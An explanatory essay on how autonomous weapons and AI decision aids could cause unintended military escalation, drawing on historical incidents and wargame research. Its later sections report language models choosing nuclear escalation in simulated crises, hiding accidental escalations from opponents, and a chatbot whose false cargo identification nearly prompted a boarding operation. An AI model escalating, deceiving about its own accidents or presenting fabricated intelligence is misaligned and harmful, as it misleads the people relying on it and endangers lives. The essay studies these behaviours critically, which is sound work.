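The sinking of Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and supplies, involved automated systems on opposing sides. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired Exocet anti-ship missiles at a British carrier group. An Exocet flies towards the target area, then switches on its own radar to find a ship. The British ships fired chaff. Twelve people died on Atlantic Conveyor, according to the official despatch in The Gazette.

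The following year, a British minister told Parliament that the missiles had failed to find a warship and had then locked on to Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983). On this account, both sides' systems did much of what their designers intended. The chaff protected the warships, and the missiles kept searching until they found a ship. A defence that diverts a weapon without destroying it can endanger somebody else, as may also have happened when Ukrainian drones strayed into Estonia in 2026.

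*Atlantic Conveyor*, an online reconstruction that draws on research by Gordon Brooks, gives chaff a smaller role. It suggests that the missiles may have followed chaff at first but then flew on towards the aircraft carrier HMS Hermes, which was facing them and so offered a small radar target. The ship Atlantic Conveyor was turning side-on and offered a larger one. Her stern should have faced the missiles, but the order from Hermes was to steer 040 degrees. The reconstruction proposes that the intended order was to turn 40 degrees to port, which would have put her on the safer course.

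The mistaken order is a plausible guess, since the former captain of Hermes could not explain the instruction when Brooks asked him. In both accounts, the missiles passed over the intended target and picked another. Chaff may have contributed, but nobody can now establish how much.

Argentina had wanted to hit a carrier, and Britain had wanted to protect the whole group, so neither side planned this result. Argentina still gained from it, because Britain lost ten helicopters with the ship. The case is good evidence that an automated weapon and an automated or semi-automated defence can together determine what is hit. It provides no evidence of runaway escalation, because the systems did not drive each other to ever stronger reactions.

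### Why testing cannot settle the question

An army can measure a, the number of shots its own weapon fires for each one received, but it also needs b, the same figure for the enemy's weapon. Testing the weapon against a copy of itself measures only a × a. If a is 0.9, that product is 0.81 and the exchange dies away. Against an enemy whose weapons fire 1.3 shots for each one received, the product would be 1.17 and the exchange would grow.

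Intelligence services can estimate the enemy's response, but a small error may reverse the conclusion. If a is 1.1 and analysts put b at 0.85, the product is 0.935, and over 20 rounds the exchange would shrink to about a quarter of its original size. If b is really 0.95, the product is 1.045, and the exchange would more than double over the same period.

The enemy also changes its software. If each side issues a new version every month, there are 144 possible pairings of versions after a year. An army that has captured an enemy drone can test its own systems against the drone's software, but that version may be out of date by the time the tests finish. Each side has good reason to keep its current version secret.

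A military can fail to predict how two systems will interact even when it owns both. The US Navy had the Jarrett's gun and the Missouri's chaff and could have tested them together in peacetime, but the burst still surprised people. A test range can reproduce only some of the combinations of distance, angle, weather and timing that occur in battle.

Working out what happened afterwards is also hard. After the flash crash, the CFTC collected the E-mini data within a few weeks because all the trading took place on one exchange. The SEC needed until mid-August to assemble comparable records for the stock market, and its staff conducted up to four long interviews a day. Researchers were still arguing about the causes years later. After a clash between two armies, each side would have only its own records, and neither would want to share them. Each side's records might show that the enemy fired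 more and that its own weapons responded according to their rules.

### How far the market comparison holds

Speed is the most obvious difference. At the booksellers' growth rate of 27% a round, a loop needs about ten rounds to grow tenfold. The table shows how long those ten rounds would take if each side waited for the other's action to arrive before replying.

| What travels between the sides | Time for one action to arrive | Time to grow tenfold |
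|---|---|---|
| Trading orders | 0.01 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Missiles at 300 m/s over 25 km | 83 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Drones at 50 m/s over 25 km | 500 seconds | 2.7 hours |
| Intercontinental missiles | 30 minutes | 10 hours |

In most of these cases, people would have time to notice the growth, though not necessarily to stop it. They could have less time if a force fires back as soon as it detects a launch, without waiting for the missile to arrive. Electronic warfare could also shorten the time, because radar, jamming and cyberattacks act almost immediately, and automated systems using them could react to each other nearly as fast as trading programs do.

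Ammunition also limits a loop of returned fire. Unlike a contract that traders could resell indefinitely, a missile can be used only once. If side A fires ten missiles in the first round and then 20% more in each round than in the one before, a stock of 100 lasts about six rounds. The shooting then has to slow down, but by then the 100 missiles may have done too much damage for either government to ignore. Raising alert levels and jamming use no ammunition, so this limit does not apply to them.

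In a market, a fall in price also tends to correct itself, because the lower price attracts buyers. The loss of a radar has no such dependable correction, since the owner may become more cautious but may also retaliate. Even in a market, the correction can fail for a few minutes when buyers do not trust what they see, as happened with the trading in Procter & Gamble.

Opposing armies also have no shared system that could pause both sides' weapons. The futures exchange could stop every participant at the same instant because all their orders passed through its computers. After the crash, the exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades, and regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares that moved by 10% or more within five minutes. In war, nobody can cancel a strike after it has landed, and any automatic pause for weapons would have to work on one side alone or depend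 on an agreement.

Slower travel and limited ammunition make a runaway exchange of fire less likely than a market crash, or at least slower and smaller, but the lack of a referee makes it harder to stop. The comparison with markets therefore fits best for jamming, cyber operations and automatic alerts, and for short-range fights in which many weapons can fire quickly. It fits poorly for missiles that people launch one at a time over long distances.

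There is little direct evidence of how opposing autonomous forces react to each other. The simulated drone swarms did not fight back, and Go has fixed rules and no hidden information, so neither set of experiments shows how two armed forces would interact. In Ukraine, the documented strikes mostly involve drones attacking vehicles, buildings or people, and there is no well-documented case of two automated weapons causing each other to fire more.

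## Could an unintended engagement start or widen a war?

On 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew more than 100 km into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India took two days to admit that its air force had launched the missile by accident. Both countries have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars with each other, but Pakistan only protested and asked for a joint inquiry.

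The missile was not an autonomous weapon, but a mistaken strike by one would put the victim's government in the same position. Nobody has documented a war that an autonomous weapon started by mistake, so the argument for concern is based on theory and older incidents like this one.

### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) uses a definition of escalation from RAND, a US research organisation. A conflict escalates when its intensity or scope grows past a threshold that at least one side considers significant.

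Accidental escalation follows from an event that nobody intended, such as a malfunction. Suppose a patrol drone mistakes a neighbouring country's fishing boat for a missile boat and sinks it, and the neighbour shells the drone's base. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose effect on the opponent the actor did not foresee. Suppose the same drone patrols five kilometres off the neighbour's coast, as its owner intended, and the neighbour takes this for preparation for an invasion and attacks first. The drone has then caused a war without malfunctioning. More reliable software could have prevented the attack on the fishing boat, but it would not have changed how the neighbour interpreted the patrol.

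Johnson also describes catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets two states against each other. For example, if hackers disrupted a state's nuclear command system, the state might blame its main rival and expect an attack. He warns that these categories overlap. If Petrov's superiors had believed the 1983 false alarm and launched missiles, an accident would have led to a deliberate nuclear attack.

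### From a mistaken attack to a war

After an unintended attack, three more things have to happen before there is a war. The victim has to read the attack as deliberate, the victim has to answer with force, and both sides have to fail to stop the exchange. The expected number of wars is then:

wars per year = n × a × b × c

Here n is the number of unintended attacks per year, and a, b and c are the chances of the three steps, each given that the one before has happened. With 40 unintended attacks a year and one chance in ten at each step, the result is 40 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04 wars a year, or one every 25 years on average. Over ten years, the chance of at least one war would be about 33%.

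These numbers are purely illustrative. Nobody has measured any of the probabilities, and small changes to them make a large difference.

| Assumptions | Expected wars per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 incidents, 10% at each step | 0.04 | 25 years |
| 40 incidents, 5% at each step | 0.005 | 200 years |
| 40 incidents, 20% at each step | 0.32 | 3 years |
| 36 incidents in calm periods at 5%, four in a crisis at 50% | 0.50 | 2 years |

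The last row's average chance at each step, 9.5%, is almost the same as the first row's, but its risk is more than ten times as high. In a crisis, all three chances rise together, because a frightened government is more likely to assume the worst and shoot back, and less likely to accept a call for calm. Almost all the risk in this example comes from the four crisis incidents, so a low average over many peaceful years would be misleading.

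A peaceful record is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Estonia's 39 drone incursions in 2026 led to no fighting, but if each had carried a 1% chance of war, there would still have been a 68% chance that none of them led to war.

The formula does not cover inadvertent escalation, in which the first act is deliberate. It also treats a war as something that either happens or doesn't. A mistaken attack during a war can widen it by bringing in another country or a new kind of target. Forces that already have orders to fire can do so with fewer new decisions.

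### Swarms facing each other at close range

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, make one of the best-known arguments that autonomous weapons would make crises more dangerous. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), they consider two swarms that watch each other at close range during a severe crisis. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a malfunction could start the shooting. At that range, a swarm that waits for a person to check might be destroyed before it could respond.

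A simple model shows why a swarm might also gain by shooting first. Suppose each side has 100 drones, and a surprise salvo destroys 60% of the enemy's. The surviving drones then fire back with the same accuracy. On average, the side that shoots first keeps 76 drones and the other side keeps 40. If neither side shoots, both keep 100.

If p is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, waiting leaves 100 × (1 − k × p) drones on average, and shooting first leaves 100 × (1 − k × (1 − k)). Shooting first saves more drones whenever:

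p > 1 − k

A swarm with 60% accuracy would have to be more than 40% sure that an attack was coming before acting, while one with 90% accuracy would need to be only 10% sure. More accurate weapons therefore make a false alarm more dangerous, even if they don't make false alarms more common.

The model includes only drone losses, but a government also wants to avoid the fight itself. If it considered a fight as bad as losing another 1,000 drones, then at 60% accuracy it would shoot first only if it were 97% sure that the enemy was about to attack. Whether Altmann and Sauer's scenario leads to shooting therefore depends on what the software is designed to protect. If a swarm were programmed or trained only to preserve itself, its software would include no reason to avoid a fight for its own sake.

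Leys (2018) raises the same possibility in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*. A state cannot be certain when its weapons might fire the first shot, because they may malfunction or may have adopted a strategy of pre-emptive strikes that their commanders did not foresee. He cites the Go program AlphaGo, whose games against itself contained moves that experts found completely alien. But a state can forbid a weapon to fire first, whatever strategy the weapon has learned. Altmann and Sauer's argument is therefore more convincing for swarms allowed to fire first than for autonomous weapons in general.

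### Conventional weapons and nuclear fears

Johnson is more concerned about inadvertent escalation between nuclear powers. He builds on the political scientist Barry Posen, who identified three main causes during the Cold War. The first is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe. The others are military doctrines that favour attack and the confusion of war.

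Suppose a state at war sends autonomous drones to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars so that its own aircraft can fly safely. The drones all hit their intended targets, but some of these radars also protect mobile nuclear missiles. The attacker only wants to win the air battle, but the enemy sees its nuclear force losing protection and moves the missiles out of their bases. The attacker's satellites detect the movement, which looks like preparation for a launch, even though both sides think they are acting defensively.

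Johnson argues that AI could aggravate this in several ways. Faster operations leave less time to work out what an opponent's action means. Dependence on digital information also makes armed forces vulnerable, which gives each side a reason to attack the other's networks first. Johnson uses the strategist Herman Kahn's image of escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from minor crises to all-out nuclear war. He thinks AI could add new rungs and shortcuts, so two governments might disagree about which rung they were on.

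Johnson argues that technology contributes to war mainly by changing what leaders believe about each other, and less through what happens on the battlefield. His argument is hard to test because the evidence would be leaders' private judgements during a crisis between nuclear powers. It also implies that whether the same drones are dangerous could depend on whether the two governments talk to each other. Horowitz's point about second-strike capability also applies, since a state that is sure its nuclear forces would survive an attack has less to fear from losing a few radars.

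### When each side claims self-defence

International law forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the authorisation of the UN Security Council. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may defend itself before an attack has begun. Those who accept such a right often use a test from an 1842 letter by the US Secretary of State Daniel Webster about a British raid on the steamer Caroline. Under this test, the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

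In his later legal article, Leys examines what happens to this rule when autonomous weapons take part in a crisis. One problem is false alarms. In the mid-1950s, a US warning system mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet missile attack, and someone in the chain of command had the sense not to react. Leys asks what would happen if a missile-defence battery near a disputed border mistook a rival's routine air patrol for an attack. Errors like the Patriot's, which killed friendly airmen during a war in 2003, could start a war if they happened in a crisis.

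Fast weapons make Webster's test seem easier to meet. If the other side's swarm can strike within seconds, there is never a moment for deliberation. A nervous government could argue that the mere presence of the swarm justifies an attack, and both governments could sincerely make this argument about each other.

An enemy could also deliberately provoke an autonomous weapon into firing first. Leys describes how the Palestinian group Hamas fired rockets from schools and hospitals in 2014 to provoke Israel into firing back. Israel could at least say that it was responding to an attack. If Hamas instead put a military radar on the roof of a school, an Israeli Harpy might attack it before anyone had fired at Israel. Israel would then look like the aggressor, and Hamas would gain a political advantage worth far more than the radar.

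This matters even if no court hears the case. Commanders often ask their lawyers before they act, and a public is more willing to fight if it believes it was attacked unlawfully, according to Leys. In the formula, a disputed first shot raises the chance that the victim responds with force.

Autonomous weapons can also restart a war that has ended. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans because they did not know that negotiators had signed a peace treaty two weeks earlier. An autonomous weapon with no radio link could also attack after a peace treaty has been signed. Leys mentions the US CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule that waits underwater until it recognises the sound of an enemy ship.

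Despite these dangers, Leys thinks autonomous weapons could make unintended escalation less likely under the right rules. A human crew will probably shoot when it believes it is about to die, whereas a machine's owner can order it to hold fire until it has been hit.

### The flash war argument

A flash war is a hypothetical conflict that automated systems start or widen faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010. Leys quotes the analyst Ulrike Franke warning that such crashes could become "flash wars".

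Scharre describes a crisis in which states, perhaps including some that normally avoid autonomous weapons, send them forward because they don't want to risk soldiers' lives. One of the weapons then fires at a target that would be legitimate in wartime, although its operators did not want to fight at that moment. Scharre points out that even a robot ordered to shoot only in self-defence could do this, and that if people died, both governments might find it hard to calm the situation.

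The speed of the exchange could make this much worse. Suppose two coastal batteries 25 km apart each have eight missiles, can launch one every three seconds, and return fire automatically when they detect a launch. If a malfunction launches one missile, both batteries will be empty about half a minute later. The first missile, flying at 300 metres per second, will not land until 83 seconds after launch. By the time either government hears about the malfunction, it can no longer prevent any of the strikes.

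At that point, however, the automatic part of the fighting is over. The exchange becomes a war only if somebody sends more missiles, moves troops or orders air strikes, which still takes human decisions and usually hours of work. A literal flash war could happen only if governments had automated these later decisions as well, or had connected so many weapons that the first exchange destroyed something neither side could ignore.

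The argument works better as a claim about the choices leaders would face. A government can apologise for a single mistaken shot. But after 16 missiles and perhaps hundreds of deaths on both sides, each government would have victims of its own and records showing that the enemy fired at it, so leaders would find it harder, though still possible, to stop.

### Why most incidents stop short of war

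Governments have often refrained from going to war over mistaken attacks that killed many people, as in these five cases, in which armed forces or their weapons hit the wrong target.

| Incident | Deaths | What the victim's government did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate Stark, 1987 | 37 | Accepted Iraq's explanation that the pilot had made a mistake |
| USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | 290 | Called it deliberate and went to the International Court of Justice |
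| Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner, 2020 | 176 | Demanded an investigation and compensation |
| Indian missile landed in Pakistan, 2022 | 0 | Protested and asked for a joint inquiry |
| Ukrainian air-defence missile landed in Poland, 2022 | 2 | Consulted its allies and investigated |

The Polish case came closest to a dangerous misreading. Early news reports blamed Russia for the missile, which would have meant that Russia had attacked a NATO country. Within about a day, Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had gone astray during a Russian attack.

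A government may believe an attack was deliberate and still decide not to retaliate, as Iran did in 1988. About two weeks after the attack, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think the unintended attack on the airliner helped to end that war, because Iranian leaders believed that the United States was about to enter it against them.

These cases are good evidence that leaders normally make a political decision before a clash becomes a war. They don't show how often leaders will choose restraint, because the countries that were hit had their own reasons to hold back. Washington was leaning towards Iraq in 1987, and Iran was exhausted in 1988. Their leaders also had days to decide, and no weapons fired back automatically in the meantime. When a war does follow an accident, people tend to remember it as having deeper causes, so lists of accidents like this one leave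 out some that led to war.

### When nobody is on board

Uncrewed weapons may also give leaders less reason to retaliate, since shooting one down kills nobody. On 20 June 2019, near the Strait of Hormuz, Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone that had cost well over $100 million. Iran said the drone had entered Iranian airspace, which the United States denied. President Donald Trump prepared strikes on Iranian targets but called them off, and wrote on Twitter that killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone.

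Trump also told reporters that he found it hard to believe the shot was intentional, though Iran insisted that it was. The possibility of a mistake gave Trump, who did not want to fight, a way to avoid it. He said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. An Iranian commander said that his forces could also have hit a crewed American aircraft flying nearby but had chosen not to.

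Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it two days later, killing about 25 people. One death led to a harsher response than the loss of a very expensive aircraft. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran fired missiles at US bases in Iraq. The missiles killed nobody, and the United States did not respond in kind, as Leys notes. These events fit the idea that deaths matter more than equipment, though the political situation had also changed between June and December.

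The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg calls this effect "remote-controlled restraint". In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he argues that losing a drone creates less demand for revenge than losing a crew, and his wargames with military officers support this.

If losing a drone does little political damage, however, states will send more of them into disputed areas, and their opponents will be more willing to shoot. Suppose uncrewed aircraft tripled the number of incidents in the first example to 120 a year but halved the chance of a forceful response to 5%. The expected number of wars would rise from 0.04 to 0.06 a year. If incidents rose only by half, to 60 a year, the expected number of wars would fall to 0.03.

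The other limit, which matters more for unintended engagements, is that the restraint seen with remote-controlled systems applies when the victim loses only a machine. If an autonomous weapon sinks a patrol boat and kills the crew, their government will hardly be calmer because the attacker had nobody on board. It might be angrier if it thinks the other side risked the sailors' lives on unreliable software. The restraint is therefore most likely when drones shoot at other drones.

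### Excuses and pretexts

If governments tend to forgive accidents, an aggressor has a reason to disguise an attack as one. It could send an autonomous weapon to destroy a radar, express regret and blame the software. The victim might not be able to disprove that explanation, especially if the weapon destroyed itself.

Such lies would also make honest explanations less believable. If nine out of ten attacks that a state calls malfunctions really are malfunctions, a victim can reasonably accept the explanation. If the state disguises more deliberate attacks this way, until half its claims are false, the victim has less reason to believe any one of them. The next real accident is then more likely to bring retaliation, even though the weapon is as reliable as before.

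The victim's government may also misuse an incident if it already wants a war, by treating an obvious accident as aggression or acting on weak evidence that an attack took place. On the night of 4 August 1964, two days after North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer, the crews of two US destroyers reported a second attack based on uncertain radar and sonar contacts. The US government ordered air strikes within hours, and three days later Congress authorised the wider use of force in Vietnam. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, later concluded that the second attack had never happened.

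Historians still disagree about how much officials believed the report and how much they welcomed it. The United States was already involved in Vietnam and might have widened the war anyway. The case is a useful correction to the more reassuring ones because political leaders who can stop an accident from becoming a war can also choose to use it to start one.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

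Faulty AI can also bring governments close to a clash without controlling any weapon. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how the military then planned to intercept the ship. According to the reporters' sources, armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air.

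Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. An analyst at a special operations command had written it with the help of AI, and a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* gives more of CNN's account. The analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report. This probably made the error harder to notice, because readers saw a finished report instead of a chatbot's answer. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Defense Department declined to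 comment on specific intelligence reports but said it rigorously verifies its intelligence.

The chatbot was decision-support software, which informs people's decisions, and not an autonomous weapon. People chose to use it, believed its answer, planned the operation and called it off. The incident shows that a false classification can prompt armed forces to act even when people make every decision, and that a late human check can stop an operation. It is not evidence that an autonomous weapon would start a war.

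The claim that it "almost started a war" is one anonymous source's opinion, and an earlier case gives some reason to doubt it. In 1993, the United States relied on mistaken intelligence, produced without a chatbot, to accuse the Chinese container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, Saudi officials inspected the ship with American experts and found none. China protested angrily, but there was no fighting.

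A forced boarding in 2026 would have been more dangerous than the agreed inspection in 1993, because sailors might have resisted and people might have died. China would also have been right to regard the boarding as deliberate, because only the reason for it was mistaken. That would raise the first of the three chances in the illustrative formula from one in ten to certainty, and the risk that this one incident led to war from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

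## What wargames and simulations have found

Researchers can't start real crises to measure the chances in that formula, so they stage imaginary ones. In a wargame, players act as governments or commanders. They choose what to do, the organisers work out the consequences, and the players respond.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, explain that wargames produce evidence about human judgement. Organisers can observe which intelligence players ignore, or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive, then ask them why they acted as they did. This is especially useful for studying nuclear war, because two nuclear-armed states have never fought one.

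A wargame is poor evidence of how often a crisis would end in war. The organisers pick a crisis tense enough to be worth playing, and the players know that nobody will die. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) adds that games push players towards action more strongly than real life does. Most games with human players are run only once or a few times. If a single game ends in escalation, the long-run escalation rate for such players in that scenario could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Even an exact rate would not give the yearly risk of war, which also depends on how often governments face such a crisis.

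### RAND's game with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory RAND report by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes a wargame about a conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. The players could choose how much their systems did without a person, and used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation.

A hypothetical example shows how the two findings could be connected. A government sets its coastal missiles to return fire automatically, to show that it will not back down. Automation makes the threat more credible because nobody has to decide to carry it out, but it also removes the chance to reconsider. A rival patrol ship then fires a warning shot, and the missiles sink it. The government chose the setting deliberately but did not foresee this result.

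The first half of this example has some experimental support. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But such a threat works only if the rival knows about it. The organisers of a game can tell the other team that a weapon is on automatic, whereas a real rival would have to believe an announcement.

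Wong and colleagues also suggest that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that losing a drone creates less demand for revenge, since an opponent who expects a milder response has less reason to hold back. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence relies on, especially those of de-escalation. For example, a captain might recognise that the crew of a ship turning away with its guns lowered wants to end a confrontation, while software that tracks only distance and speed would register a ship still within range.

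The RAND game is good evidence that people may use autonomy settings as signals, because the players thought of doing so themselves. It is weaker evidence about how quickly conflicts escalate, because people wrote the rules for how the game's machines behaved. If those rules make automatic weapons return fire at once, fast escalation is partly a result of the rules. Wong and colleagues recommend further games with other scenarios.

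### Other games with human players

Another RAND team studied autonomous vehicles in battle rather than in a political crisis. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop game for two experiments with company-sized forces. One included remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, and the other gave vehicles AI that helped them understand their surroundings. Because the researchers changed the game's rules and the statistics that determine how well each vehicle fights, the games could show how commanders might use such vehicles but not how well real ones would perform.

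The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, ran crisis games in early 2023 for people with at least ten years' experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes how the games varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. If players are chosen at random to be told that the rival relies on AI, and they escalate more often than players who aren't told, the knowledge probably caused the difference.

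Finding enough players is difficult. Suppose autonomous weapons raised the share of games that end in escalation from 20% to 30%. Researchers would need about 290 games with the weapons and 290 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 games of each, they would most likely miss it, so a small study with human players that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none.

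### The first simulations with language models

Language models can play hundreds of games in hours, which removes the shortage of players but changes what the games measure. The first widely cited study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each run, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days and chose their actions from a list of 27. The team ran each of three scenarios ten times with each model.

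The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation through 4 for posturing and 28 for violent escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. Most of the models escalated, and some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The scores depend partly on the weights, since one nuclear attack counts as much as 15 acts of posturing, but the rare nuclear attacks are worrying whatever the weights.

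Rivera's team had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with more than a hundred national-security experts in the same two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that also depended on the model.

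The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion between the players or simply to state what the team would do. In the simulated discussions, the players hardly responded to one another, and changing their backgrounds and preferences did not affect the outcome as it should have. The models were therefore poor substitutes for a group of human experts, even when they made the same final choices.

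The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the results are not evidence of what a model would recommend in late 2026. The studies are still useful for their methods and as a warning about how much the set-up can affect the result.

### What the 95% figure counts

In February 2026, newspapers reported that AI models had used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated wars. The figure comes from simulations by Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, who had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

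On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each a number for scoring, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only descriptions.

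| What happened in a game | Games out of 21 |
|---|---|
| At least one side made a nuclear signal, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons | 21 |
| Both sides made a nuclear signal | 20 |
| At least one side chose or reached an action numbered 450 or higher | 20 |
| At least one side chose or reached an action numbered 850 or higher | 16 |

Two different results are both 95%, and people have confused them. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for signals, but Payne's quotation further down the article uses it for tactical nuclear strikes. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* also uses it for strikes.

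Even the figure for strikes may be slightly too high, because two of the actions numbered 450 or higher are only threats, a threat to destroy major cities (850) and a final warning (950). Payne writes that three times in the tournament, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were three separate games with no strike, the models still used nuclear weapons in 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

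The 95% also refers to whole games, not single decisions. An average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, 95% of games would include at least one. The decisions were not independent, but the calculation shows how a model can decide against nuclear strikes most of the time and still use them in almost every long game.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of the other cases and several tactical strikes in the other, and a rule that simulated accidents escalated both to all-out war.

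### Accidents that nobody admitted

The accident rule in Payne's study is more relevant to unintended engagements than the study's headline figure. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only that side learned that the change was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in total.

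The instructions prompted a side to consider explaining the mistake in its next public statement, but none explained it. Some models reasoned that the accident might help them by making them look reckless. Their opponents generally treated the accidents as deliberate and took them as evidence of the other side's character.

India, by comparison, admitted its accidental missile launch of 2022. It had a strong reason to calm Pakistan, but Payne's rules gave the models little reason to be honest. The side that took the more severe action on a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, so an accident could leave the side responsible better off. The result illustrates well how an accident can look like aggression, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model told to prevent war would hide an accident.

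### Did the models or the rules cause the escalation?

Payne's rules also help explain why no model ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. A side won by gaining enough territory, and conceding while the opponent escalated usually meant losing some. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, the models were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

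Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear strikes in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline and in all of its appearances in games with one. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, because he did not test the same scenario with and without a deadline.

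League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result with different rules. The two simulated countries had a border dispute, and the models could describe any action in their own words instead of choosing from a list. When the models set their own goals, they avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. Giving one country new tactical nuclear weapons did not change this. But when the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

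This suggests that an instruction to win matters more than an extra weapon, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of actions explains why their results differ from Payne's. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying each factor separately.

Panda and Reddie suspect that the training text is the cause instead. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and far less is about how to accept a defeat or end a war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public documents would learn more from the threats than from the doubts.

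These explanations are compatible, since an instruction to win could bring out what a model has learned from the strategists. But the rules cannot be the whole explanation, because models behaved very differently under the same rules. In the scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, while Claude escalated to threatening cities in its game with Gemini.

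If escalation depends on instructions, better instructions should reduce it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in a wargame from an earlier study. This is encouraging for people who want to use such models as advisers, but a model that needs careful instructions to be safe can become dangerous when a user doesn't provide them.

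### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single decisions, which are easier to study than whole games. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and varied which country had to decide and how the scenario described the stakes. This produced 9,514 questions, and each model answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

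The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM, and nearly all of these were threats. Google's Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but only 1.9% of the time, and it was also the most likely to choose no escalation. If each of the 31 decisions in an average game of Payne's carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, it would occur in about 45% of games.

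The benchmark also shows that small changes to a question can affect the models' choices. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the deciding country was North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when added sentences said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike. In cases about escalation, all five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time.

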